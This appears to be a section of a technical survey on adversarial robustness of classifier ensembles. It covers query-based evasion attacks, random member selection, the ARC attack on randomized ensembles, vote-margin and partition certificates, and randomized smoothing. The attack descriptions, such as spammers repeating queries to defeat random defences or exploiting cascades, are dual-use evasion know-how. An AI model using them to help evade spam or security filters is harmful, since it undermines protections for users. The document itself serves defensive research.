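Later attacks use their queries more efficiently. HopSkipJump first locates the boundary by repeated halving, as the spammer did. Ten halvings narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attack then makes many small random changes to the image at the boundary and checks which ones keep the wrong label. It estimates the gradient by adding up those changes and subtracting the others, follows the estimate for one step, and then returns to the boundary.

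RayS searches for a nearby boundary without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, and flips the signs of blocks of pixels to find a direction in which the boundary is closer. It can usually reject a bad direction with one query, by testing it at the shortest boundary distance found so far. *ADBA* (2024) also saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in either. It beat four earlier label-query attacks on six ImageNet models.

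### Fixed votes and random answers

Voting does not hinder this search. The ensemble returns one label per input, so it has one boundary, and the attacker does not need the gradient that voting removes. With three members and two labels, the result flips where one member changes its answer while the other two disagree. Near such a point, the attacker is in effect attacking that one member. In the network traffic tests in the previous section, HopSkipJump got past ensembles of tree models nearly every time.

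Choosing an ensemble member at random to answer each query hinders attacks that search for the decision boundary. Where the members disagree, the same input can get different labels on different queries, and one misleading label can send the attacker's binary search for the boundary into the wrong half. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) cites evidence that even a little random noise can be enough to stop such attacks.

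An attacker can average out the noise from the random choice of model by repeating each query. If 90% of the members call an input spam, the majority of five answers is "spam" 99% of the time. If 60% do, the majority of five is "spam" only 68% of the time, and the attacker needs roughly 100 answers to be confident. Most of the extra queries therefore go to inputs on which the members are almost evenly split.

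*PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers. It chooses the number of queries at each step so that its estimates stay as good as the original attack's. In tests, its performance varied little across several kinds and amounts of randomness, including published random defences. On classifiers with almost no randomness, it needed few more queries than HopSkipJump.

### Two models with opposite weaknesses

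Choosing a model at random can protect against an attacker who knows every model in the ensemble perfectly. Suppose an input has one feature, x = 0, which the attacker can change by up to 1. Model A gets the input wrong if x reaches 1, and model B gets it wrong if x falls to −1. If the designer always uses the same model, the attacker can make the change that fools it, so the worst-case accuracy is 0%.

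Suppose the designer tosses a coin to choose between A and B for each query, after the attacker has chosen the change. Raising x fools only A and lowering it fools only B, so either change works half the time and the worst-case accuracy is 50%. If the designer used A 70% of the time, the attacker would target A and accuracy would fall to 30%. If a single change fooled both models, the coin would make no difference and accuracy would be 0%.

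Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that for any fixed classifier there is a random one that is more robust, because an attacker who doesn't know which classifier will answer has to hedge. Their method, boosted adversarial training, trains one network by ordinary adversarial training, trains a second on images manipulated to fool the first, and picks one of the two at random for each query. Each answer takes no more computation than with a single network. On CIFAR-10, the pair appeared to be about 15 percentage points more robust than one adversarially trained network.

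### Why the standard attack stalls

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain came from a flaw in the test. The usual attack on a random defence is PGD on the average error over all the random choices. In the example above, the gradients of A and B cancel at x = 0, as members' gradients can in an averaged ensemble, so PGD never moves. The measured accuracy is therefore 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

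The attack can also change the input and still fail. Suppose two linear models use different features, both have a margin of 0.9 and weights of length 1, and the l2 budget is 1. Using the whole budget on one feature fools one model. PGD on the average error splits the budget, moving each feature by 0.71, and fools neither. More search would not help, because the split change has the higher average error, 0.60 against 0.54. The average error is the wrong target, since an attacker gains nothing from bringing two models close to a mistake. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, PGD with ten random restarts did slightly worse than PGD with none.

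Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), deals with the members one at a time:

1. Sort the members by how often the ensemble uses them, most used first.
2. For the next member, find the direction that reaches its boundary soonest.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current change to fool this member, and scale the total back to the budget.
4. Keep the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

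For linear models with two labels, if every member classifies the input correctly and some allowed change would fool at least one of them, ARC provably finds such a change. PGD on the average error has no such guarantee. For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current input and repeats the procedure in small steps.

The table gives robust accuracy for pairs made by boosted adversarial training. The l-infinity budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other data sets.

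| Data and network | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, PGD on the average error | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The pair did worse than the single network in every case. The second network seems to have contributed almost nothing. The ensembles used the first network about 90% of the time. If an attack always fooled the second network, and fooled the first as often as it does alone, the ResNet-20 pair would have an accuracy of 41.1% (90% of the single network's 45.7%), close to the measured 40.7%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, always using the first network gave the highest accuracy under ARC.

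Random choice was also tested on three networks trained with DVERGE, the method that gives members different weak features. At 8/255, accuracy was 14.9% under ARC, compared with 43.4% under PGD on the average error. Random choice had looked promising because each network correctly labelled about 87% of the images manipulated to fool another.

### When random choice helps

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the exact condition for two models. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each model wrong. Let r be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. Random choice beats the better of the two models exactly when

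r > |η₁ − η₂|

An even random choice fails only half the time on the inputs counted in r, where either model alone would always fail, so its failure rate is (η₁ + η₂)/2 − r/2. Suppose r is 20%. If the models fail on 50% and 60% of inputs, random choice fails on 45%, which is better than either. If they fail on 50% and 80%, it fails on 55%, so the designer should use the better model alone.

The designer never needs an uneven mixture of two models. The failure rate changes linearly between always using one model and choosing either with equal probability, so it is lowest at one of these two ends.

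The condition explains why boosted adversarial training failed. The first ResNet-20 was wrong on about 54% of attacked images. If the second was wrong on nearly all of them, as the figures above suggest, random choice could help only if r were above 46%. The two models in a random pair need to be about equally robust and to fail under different changes, and training one only on the other's weaknesses does not produce such a pair.

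The 50% figure in the coin example also assumes that the attacker gets one try. A spammer who sends the same email five times gets at least one copy through 97% of the time, whereas a fixed filter that blocks the first copy blocks the other four. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly make a defence more vulnerable to persistent attackers, that defences often do not need it, and that designers should avoid it where they can.

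Reported results depend on how a study counts success. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if the altered input fools the model in the majority of its runs. By that rule, a change that works half the time counts as a failure, so the coin-tossing ensemble is 100% accurate. Its expected accuracy is 50%, and its accuracy against the persistent spammer is 3%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker needs only one success.

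### Random subsets of features

Spam researchers tried random choice well before it was used in image recognition. In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed hiding a filter's exact decision rule by adding randomness to an ensemble, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. Their filter chose among 100 sets of weights for its members and was harder for simulated attackers to evade.

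Instead of changing the weights, a designer can train ensemble members on different random subsets of the features and pick one at random to answer each query. The attacker then can't tell which features will affect a given answer. Averaging the members has a different effect, which is to make the weights more even, as an earlier section explained.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tested random choice of model on 2,000 emails, half of them spam. They compressed about 250,000 word features into 20 and compared one filter that used all 20 with two filters that used ten each, drawn at random. With no attack, the single filter was 98.4% accurate and the random pair 96.2%. Under attack, the single filter's accuracy fell to 66.1% and the pair's only to 86.8%.

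The attack was mild. Colbaugh and colleagues calculated it from a game between spammer and filter, in which the spammer applies one shift to every email and is penalised for large shifts. A real spammer can tailor the changes to each email and learn from the ones that get blocked. The shift also applied to the 20 compressed features, and the result may not match any actual email. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) also reported gains on spam and network intrusions from adding randomness to a random forest in both training and use.

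Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested an attacker who learns from queries. They used five data sets, including phishing websites and mouse movements used to tell people from bots. The defence was an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on half of the features. The attacker sent test inputs, noted which ones the system accepted, and generated new inputs near those.

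Between 93% and 99.6% of the resulting inputs got past an ordinary majority vote, almost the same share as got past a single SVM that used few features. Sethi and colleagues then randomized the answer. If 80% of the members voted "legitimate", the system gave that answer 80% of the time, which is equivalent to asking one member chosen at random. This reduced the attack's success rate by 22.9% on average.

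The attacker recovered most of this loss by sending every test input five times and keeping only those that the system accepted every time. An input that 98% of the members accept passes this check 90% of the time, but one that 60% accept passes only 8% of the time. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to about 5% below the rate against the majority vote.

The random answers also revealed information that a majority vote hides, since a vote returns only "accepted" or "blocked". With random answers, an attacker who repeats a query 100 times can estimate the share of members that accept the input to within about five percentage points, and then check whether each small edit raises that share. Smutz and Stavrou had advised keeping this share secret.

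Sethi and colleagues also had the attacker use an ensemble to copy what the defender's models had learned about the features. The attacker trained models on random subsets of the features, using the defender's answers to the test inputs, and discarded inputs on which these models disagreed. The remaining inputs looked legitimate in nearly all their features. 99.9% of them got past the majority vote, and far fewer fell in the region where the defender's models disagreed. On the phishing data, the share in that region dropped from 62% to 19%, so an alarm based on disagreement would have missed most of the attack.

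They propose leaving half of the features out of the deployed classifier and training a second model on them to detect attacks. Queries then can't reveal how much the hidden features matter. Just as many malicious inputs got through, but on the phishing data 56% of them fell in the region of disagreement, compared with 19% when the classifier used every feature. Ordinary accuracy dropped from 93.1% to 89.4%.

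The attackers in these tests had an easier task than most spammers, because any accepted input counted as a success, even if it no longer did anything harmful. A spammer has to start from a particular message and keep it readable.

### RESSAP

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (RESSAP; Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines random choice of ensemble members with feature selection. RESSAP starts from a trained classifier and gives each feature two scores. One measures how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled, and the other measures how little accuracy changes when they are slightly noisy. RESSAP ranks the features by each score and by their sum, builds subsets of different sizes from the top of the rankings, and trains one member on each subset with added noise. For every query it picks about a third of the members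 at random and adds up their probabilities.

The attack was Multi-Line Search, an older label-query method that looks for the boundary along many directions by repeated halving. The table shows the results of removing one part of the defence at a time. The last column gives the share of inputs for which the attacker needed more queries than against the original SVM.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success | Needed more queries than the SVM |
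|---|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without added noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |
| Without selecting features | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |

Random choice lowered the attack's success by only three percentage points, while selecting the features lowered it by 19. Random choice had a larger effect on the number of queries, but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues give the counts only in plots, so it is unclear whether the attacker typically needed a few more queries or many times more.

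The evidence for RESSAP is thin in other ways too. The data were 600 artificial points with ten features, each labelled by whether its distance from the origin was above the median. The researchers used a single attack method, designed for classifiers that give consistent answers, and did not let the attacker repeat queries. The results of Sethi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who repeated queries might recover much of the difference. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues say they still need to test RESSAP on real data and compare it with other robust designs.

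### Attacking through a copy of the defence

An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute model that imitates the defence (see the first section). Mahmood and colleagues attacked nine defences this way. Their attacker had some or all of the defence's training images and used six standard gradient attacks on each substitute.

Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an unprotected network. Two of these seven were ensembles from the previous section. ADP did slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The ensemble based on error-correcting codes was usually worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and about seven points better on Fashion-MNIST. Both had already failed against white-box attacks, and these results show that they give little protection against weaker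 attackers either.

A third ensemble, Buffer Zones, did much better. Each member applies its own secret change to the image, and the system rejects the image unless all members agree. This raised accuracy by 67 points against one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, partly because the attacker can't use rejected images to train a copy of the model. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points. A defence that applied up to ten random alterations to every image lost even more accuracy on ordinary images, classifying only about 48% of those in CIFAR-10 correctly with all ten in use.

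Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely only on queries, arguing that randomness easily defeats them. PopSkipJump, which appeared a year later, weakens that argument.

A defence against attacks transferred from substitute models can make direct query attacks more effective. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It tested the networks against attacks transferred from ten substitute models and against Square Attack, which uses the model's scores and was allowed 500 queries per image. The perturbation limit was 8/255. The table shows the results for ensembles of seven networks on CIFAR-10.

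| Training data | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members use all the data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| All members use all the data | 0.0001 | 87% | 52% | 28% |
| Each member has its own part | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Each member has its own part | 0.0001 | 65% | 61% | 20% |

Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a low learning rate produces networks whose gradients change quickly as the input changes. These gradients are less similar to those of the attacker's substitutes, so attacks transfer badly, but the true boundary is also closer to the input, so a direct search finds it sooner. This is hard to reconcile with TRS, which was designed to have smooth members in order to reduce transfer between them. Both papers use an upper limit on transfer that rises when gradients change faster, so Zimmer and Karame's result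 depends on the loss of similarity outweighing that rise.

At the usual learning rate of 0.1, ensembles resisted transfer attacks much better when each member trained on its own part of the data than when every member trained on all of it. Tuning the settings for both attacks at once gave one such five-member ensemble 87% ordinary accuracy, 62% under transfer attacks and 44% under query attacks. Adversarial training still did better, with about 69% under transfer attacks, 68% under query attacks and almost the same ordinary accuracy. The query attack used 500 queries, only a tenth of what it uses in AutoAttack, so the accuracies under it are probably too high for all of these models.

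### What extra queries cost the attacker

A defence that forces an attacker to send more queries makes an attack harder, but the manipulated inputs that fool the model still exist. The extra queries matter when the service monitors its users. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) considers security systems that log queries and can slow down or block a suspicious user. A spammer whose test account the provider closes after 50 blocked messages can't run a search that needs 10,000. If the service does not limit queries, or the attacker can open many accounts, the attacker can complete the same search with enough time and money. The limit on queries protects the system, and the random ensemble makes that limit more effective.

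Attackers who have a good copy of the defence need few queries or none, so a query limit does little against them. They can compute the average over all members exactly, or use an attack such as ARC.

A designer can also prevent averaging by making the random choice once for each input and then always repeating it. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping people from copying a model through its answers, does this because if the answers to a repeated query varied randomly, anyone could recover the clean signal by asking many times. In an ensemble, a fixed secret function of the input would select the member, so a spammer would gain nothing by resending an identical email. But if the selection changes with every small edit, the spammer can get a new draw by adding a different harmless word to each copy.

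## Ensembles with a proven guarantee

Randomising answers and restricting queries only slow an attacker down, whereas a certificate proves that no change within a set limit can succeed. For some ensembles, counting the votes is enough to prove this.

### The vote-margin certificate

Suppose a spam filter has 20 members and divides its vocabulary among them, so that each word affects only one member. An email gets 14 votes for "spam" and 6 for "legitimate", a lead of 8. Changing one word can switch at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which cuts the lead by 2. After three changed words, "spam" still leads by at least 11 to 9, but a fourth could tie the vote. In general, a label is safe against r changed features if its lead is greater than 2r, so this email has a certificate for r = 3.

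The argument lets a changed feature take any value and assumes that the member using it then votes however the attacker likes. It requires separate blocks, because if each member used a random half of the words, changing one word could affect about ten members and reverse the result. The members' outputs must also be combined by voting rather than averaging, since one extreme score could decide an average.

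Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) used this argument in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* to estimate the worst error an attacker could cause. An attacker who controls c members can overturn the vote only where the correct label leads by 2c votes or fewer, so a designer can count such cases in ordinary test data. Their 25-member ensemble for recognising italic letters had an error rate of about 6%, which could rise to at most about 10% if an attacker controlled any five features of every image.

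Doubling the number of changes an ensemble can withstand requires halving the features per member. With 900 features, nine members get 100 each, and a unanimous vote withstands four changes. Eighteen members get 50 each and withstand eight, provided that 50 features are still enough for each to vote correctly.

Sometimes the features are not redundant. Mesterharm and colleagues describe a label that requires three particular features out of 1,000, and no others carry the same information. Each member would need almost 800 features for an even chance of seeing all three, so one changed feature would affect most of the members. In their test on census records, they used only three members because accuracy on unaltered records fell quickly with more. They also advise keeping any feature computed from others in the same block as its sources, since one change could otherwise affect several members.

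### Separate blocks of features

The same proof can cover manipulated training data. An attacker who controls one sensor in a network can falsify its readings in every training example and in new inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this attacker can affect only one member if each member trains only on its own block of features. They call the method feature partition aggregation. A feature counts once towards r, whether the attacker alters it in training, in the new input or in both.

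With more than two labels, a plain vote wastes some information. Suppose ten members vote 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 2 for frog. Dog leads by 2, so one changed vote could produce a tie, and the certificate is r = 0. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off, an idea from earlier work on poisoned training data. The two labels with the most votes enter a second round, in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If the members that chose cat or frog all rank dog second, dog beats cat by 7 to 3, and the certificate rises to r = 1.

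The table compares their method with randomised ablation, which classifies up to 100,000 copies of each input, each with most of its features hidden at random. The guarantee from randomised ablation covers changes to the new input only. The median certificate is the number of changes that the classifier provably withstands on at least half of the test inputs, with wrong answers counted as failures. The last two data sets require numerical predictions, which count as correct if they are within 3 °C for temperatures or 15% for house prices.

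| Data | Features | Median certificate: feature blocks | Median certificate: ablation | Accuracy: feature blocks | Accuracy: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Temperatures | 128 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% |

The CIFAR-10 ensemble has 115 members, so each sees about nine pixels of the picture. A setting with a median certificate of ten pixels has 75.0% accuracy, while an ordinary network gets about 95% right. Spreading each member's pixels evenly over the picture, instead of choosing them at random, raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. Certifying one picture took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation.

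Certificates against changes to a few pixels also cover stickers, which can change every pixel in one small patch. An ensemble of 180 members certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against any change to 24 pixels. BagCert, a defence designed for patches, certified 43.1% to 60.2%, depending on the patch's shape, but its guarantee assumes a single patch of a known size.

### Separate blocks of training data

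A designer can also divide up the training examples instead of the features. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), each example goes to exactly one member, and the members vote. Adding or deleting one example changes at most one vote so, as before, the prediction is safe against r such changes if the lead is greater than 2r. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, which may go to a different member.

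The proof depends on how examples are assigned to members and on training being repeatable. Levine and Feizi assign each image by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of members. The assignment depends on that image alone, whereas dealing examples out in order would let one planted example move all the later ones to different members. They also sort each block and fix the random seeds, so that training on the same block always produces the same member.

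| Data | Members | Examples per member | Accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
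| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On digits, members that are wrong half the time are still accurate as a group, because their mistakes are spread over nine labels. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small blocks, so adding members lowers both accuracy and the certificate. Nine planted pictures are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The spam filter discussed earlier, with 200 planted emails among 20,000, would need a lead of more than 400 votes for a guarantee. That takes at least 401 members that all agree, each trained on about 50 emails. Separate blocks make the proof simple but leave each member with as little data as bagging did.

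Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every member can then learn the structure of the images from all the training images, without their labels, and only the labels have to be split into separate blocks. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels.

Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), later refined the vote count by reusing each example in several members according to a fixed pattern. This gives each member more data and can enlarge the certificates. There may be little more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when their members learn from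 data as efficiently as possible.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one changed label is enough to control a member. It computes how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each member's vote, then finds the fewest label changes that would change the ensemble's result. If every member in a 14 to 6 vote can withstand one wrong label in its block, an attacker needs two changes per vote, and the certificate rises from three labels to seven.

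*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of connected objects, such as accounts linked by messages. Because these objects are not independent, it is hard to divide them so that one poisoned object or link still affects only one block.

### Randomised smoothing

Vote counting works well against an attacker who changes a few features completely, but randomised smoothing is better suited to one who changes many features slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put smoothing into its usual form in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise added to every feature, and returns the most common label. A small shift in the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

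Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, give the size of the guarantee. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, with p above one half, no change with an l2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. R is called the certified radius. It equals the distance to the boundary if the boundary is flat, which is the worst case for a given p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.26 when p is 70%, 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%.

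No one can calculate p exactly for a large network. The usual procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the limit is no higher than one half, the classifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to recognise.

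### Smoothing an ensemble

An ensemble can replace the single network. For each noisy copy, it averages its members' raw scores and picks a label, and the procedure counts these labels as before. The proof still holds because the whole ensemble acts as one classifier.

The benefit follows from the variance formula given earlier. Suppose that over the noisy copies, one network's margin for the winning label is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The label then wins 69% of the copies, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.25. If the margins of ten such networks have a pairwise correlation of 0.4 over the noise, their average still has mean 0.5, but its variance falls to 0.46. The label now wins 77% of the copies, and the radius rises to 0.37. Where the mean margin is below zero, the ensemble is wrong on more of the copies than a single network.

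Horváth and colleagues applied a similar calculation to real networks. For one image, an ensemble of 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by only 28%. Extra copies improve the estimate of p but don't change p.

The table shows certified accuracy, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. All the networks were ResNet-110s, a larger version of the ResNet-20, and σ was 0.5.

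| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noisy images | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Noise, plus a penalty for inconsistent answers | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Noise, plus a penalty for inconsistent answers | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| Noise and adversarial training | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
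| Noise and adversarial training | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

The test used 500 pictures, so differences of a point or less mean little. At a radius of 1.5, the ensemble gained 2 to 4 points with each kind of training, while better training of a single network gained up to 17. With training on noisy images, three ResNet-20s beat one ResNet-110 although together they had only 47% as many parameters. Diversity-trained ensembles have not been compared with single networks by size.

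The members differed only in their random starting points. Three to five of them provided most of the gain.

### Gradient diversity and confidence

A separate team, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out which properties of the members matter. For a given rival label, let m be the members' average lead in probability, g the length of the average gradient of those leads, and β a limit on how quickly the gradients can change. A weighted average of the members is provably robust to l2 changes smaller than r if, for every rival label,

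g ≤ m/r − βr

and it can't be robust if g > m/r + βr for any of them. Between these two limits, the theorem gives no answer.

For two equally weighted members with leads of 0.5, gradients of length 1 and β = 0.2, the proof covers changes up to 0.46 if the gradients are parallel (g = 1) and up to 0.60 if they are perpendicular (g = 0.71). Raising the average lead to 0.7 has a similar effect, extending the limit for parallel gradients to 0.62. Diverse gradients and confident members therefore both help. With perpendicular gradients and leads of 0.5, changes between 0.60 and 0.98 remain undecided, and this gap widens as β grows.

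Ordinary networks have such a large β that the theorem certifies almost nothing. Averaging a network's probabilities over noise caps β at 2/σ², but computing the averaged gradients precisely still takes too much computation. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design the training, and certify the trained ensemble by smoothing it as described above. Their training penalizes similar gradients and rewards large leads.

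On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 21.9% for a single network, 24.2% for an ordinary ensemble of three and 30.3% for three networks trained this way. At a radius of 2.0, the new training raised the best previous result from 16.0% to 20.3%. The 30.3% is almost the same as the 30.4% that Horváth and colleagues got from ten networks without any diversity term. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose their settings separately, but it suggests that diversity training can raise certified accuracy about as much as adding several networks.

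### Running costs and newer results

Yang and colleagues report that their diversity training adds little time, but certification still requires running every network in the ensemble on every noisy copy of the input. With ten networks and 100,000 copies, certifying one picture takes a million network evaluations.

Horváth and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways. They choose the radius in advance and start with 100 copies, continuing to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the answer is still unclear. They also skip the remaining members when the first five agree. Together these steps made an ensemble of ten up to 67 times faster to certify at a radius of 0.25, and 12 times faster at 1.5, with no loss of accuracy. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) saves computation by giving one network several output heads instead of training several networks.

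Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train five networks with different amounts of noise and weight their votes by each one's certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their ensemble certified 23% of pictures at a radius of 1.0, compared with 20% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 15% for one network. The gain looks less impressive because Horváth and colleagues had earlier certified 22.0% with a single network of the same design, at the same noise and radius. The ensemble took 162 seconds to process 10,000 pictures, about five times as long as a single network.

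Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded much less often against their ensemble. They designed each attack against a single member, so the result measures only how well such attacks transfer to the whole ensemble. Their certificates do not depend on this result.

### How a cascade voids the proof

A cascading ensemble runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that a member can certify. If none can certify its prediction, the cascade returns the last member's prediction without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cascade's certificates can be false even if every member's certificates are true.

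Suppose the first of two spam filters narrowly labels an email legitimate but can't certify that label, while the second certifies that the email is spam. The cascade returns "spam, certified". The spammer then makes a small change that moves the email further into the region the first filter labels legitimate, until that filter can certify its answer. The cascade now returns "legitimate, certified". The second filter's certificate was correct, because that filter would still label the email spam, but the cascade no longer uses its answer.

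Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness and ran it on published cascades of up to seven networks. The table shows some of the results.

| Data and budget | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l-infinity 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Digits, l2 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
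| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

They conclude that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results support this for most of the digit cascades but for none of the CIFAR-10 ones. The attack still found manipulated inputs for between 3% and 18% of the pictures that the CIFAR-10 cascades had certified, so the guarantee was false for those cascades too.

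They also give a voting rule that keeps the proof valid. Only members without a certificate can change their votes within the budget, so the rule counts all their votes for the strongest rival. The ensemble's answer is safe if its certified votes outnumber the rival's total. With three members, two certified votes for the same label are enough.

Suppose each of three members is correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs. If they all cover the same 50, the vote certifies 50. If two members cover each of 75 inputs, the vote certifies 75. But if the three overlap as little as possible, 50 inputs have two members covering them and the other 50 have only one, so the vote again certifies 50. The members therefore need to differ, but not too much. Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy this way on real data.

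### Which changes the proofs cover

| Method | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks of features | any change to up to r features, in training data, new inputs or both | a slight change to every feature; entire planted examples |
| Separate blocks of training data | up to r planted or deleted examples | manipulation of the new input alone |
| Smoothed ensemble | changes to the new input with an l2 size below R | larger changes; altered training data |

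The second row partly covers hidden triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that separate blocks of training data protect against these triggers if they work only because the attacker planted examples containing them.

Separate feature blocks give no guarantee against an attacker who may change every feature a little, because the proof depends on how many features are altered, however small the changes. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, so every member receives altered pixels and we have to assume that every vote could flip. This agrees with the earlier linear example, in which separate blocks made an l-infinity attack no harder.

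Smoothing covers small changes to every pixel, but its guarantee shrinks when converted to a limit of 8/255 per colour value. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 colour values has an l2 size of about 1.74. At an l2 radius of 1.75, the best ensemble tested by Horváth and colleagues certified 25.0% of pictures, while the best adversarially trained network keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The gap in true robustness may be smaller, since the certified figure is a lower bound and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

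Mesterharm and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of protection by building the vote from members that already resist small changes to all their features. Suppose that in the 14 to 6 vote, 12 of the 14 "spam" voters are certified against such changes. At worst, the other eight members all vote "legitimate", which leaves a lead of 4. The "spam" verdict then holds under small changes to every feature plus any change to one of them. The plain count allowed any changes to three features, but only if the others stayed the same.

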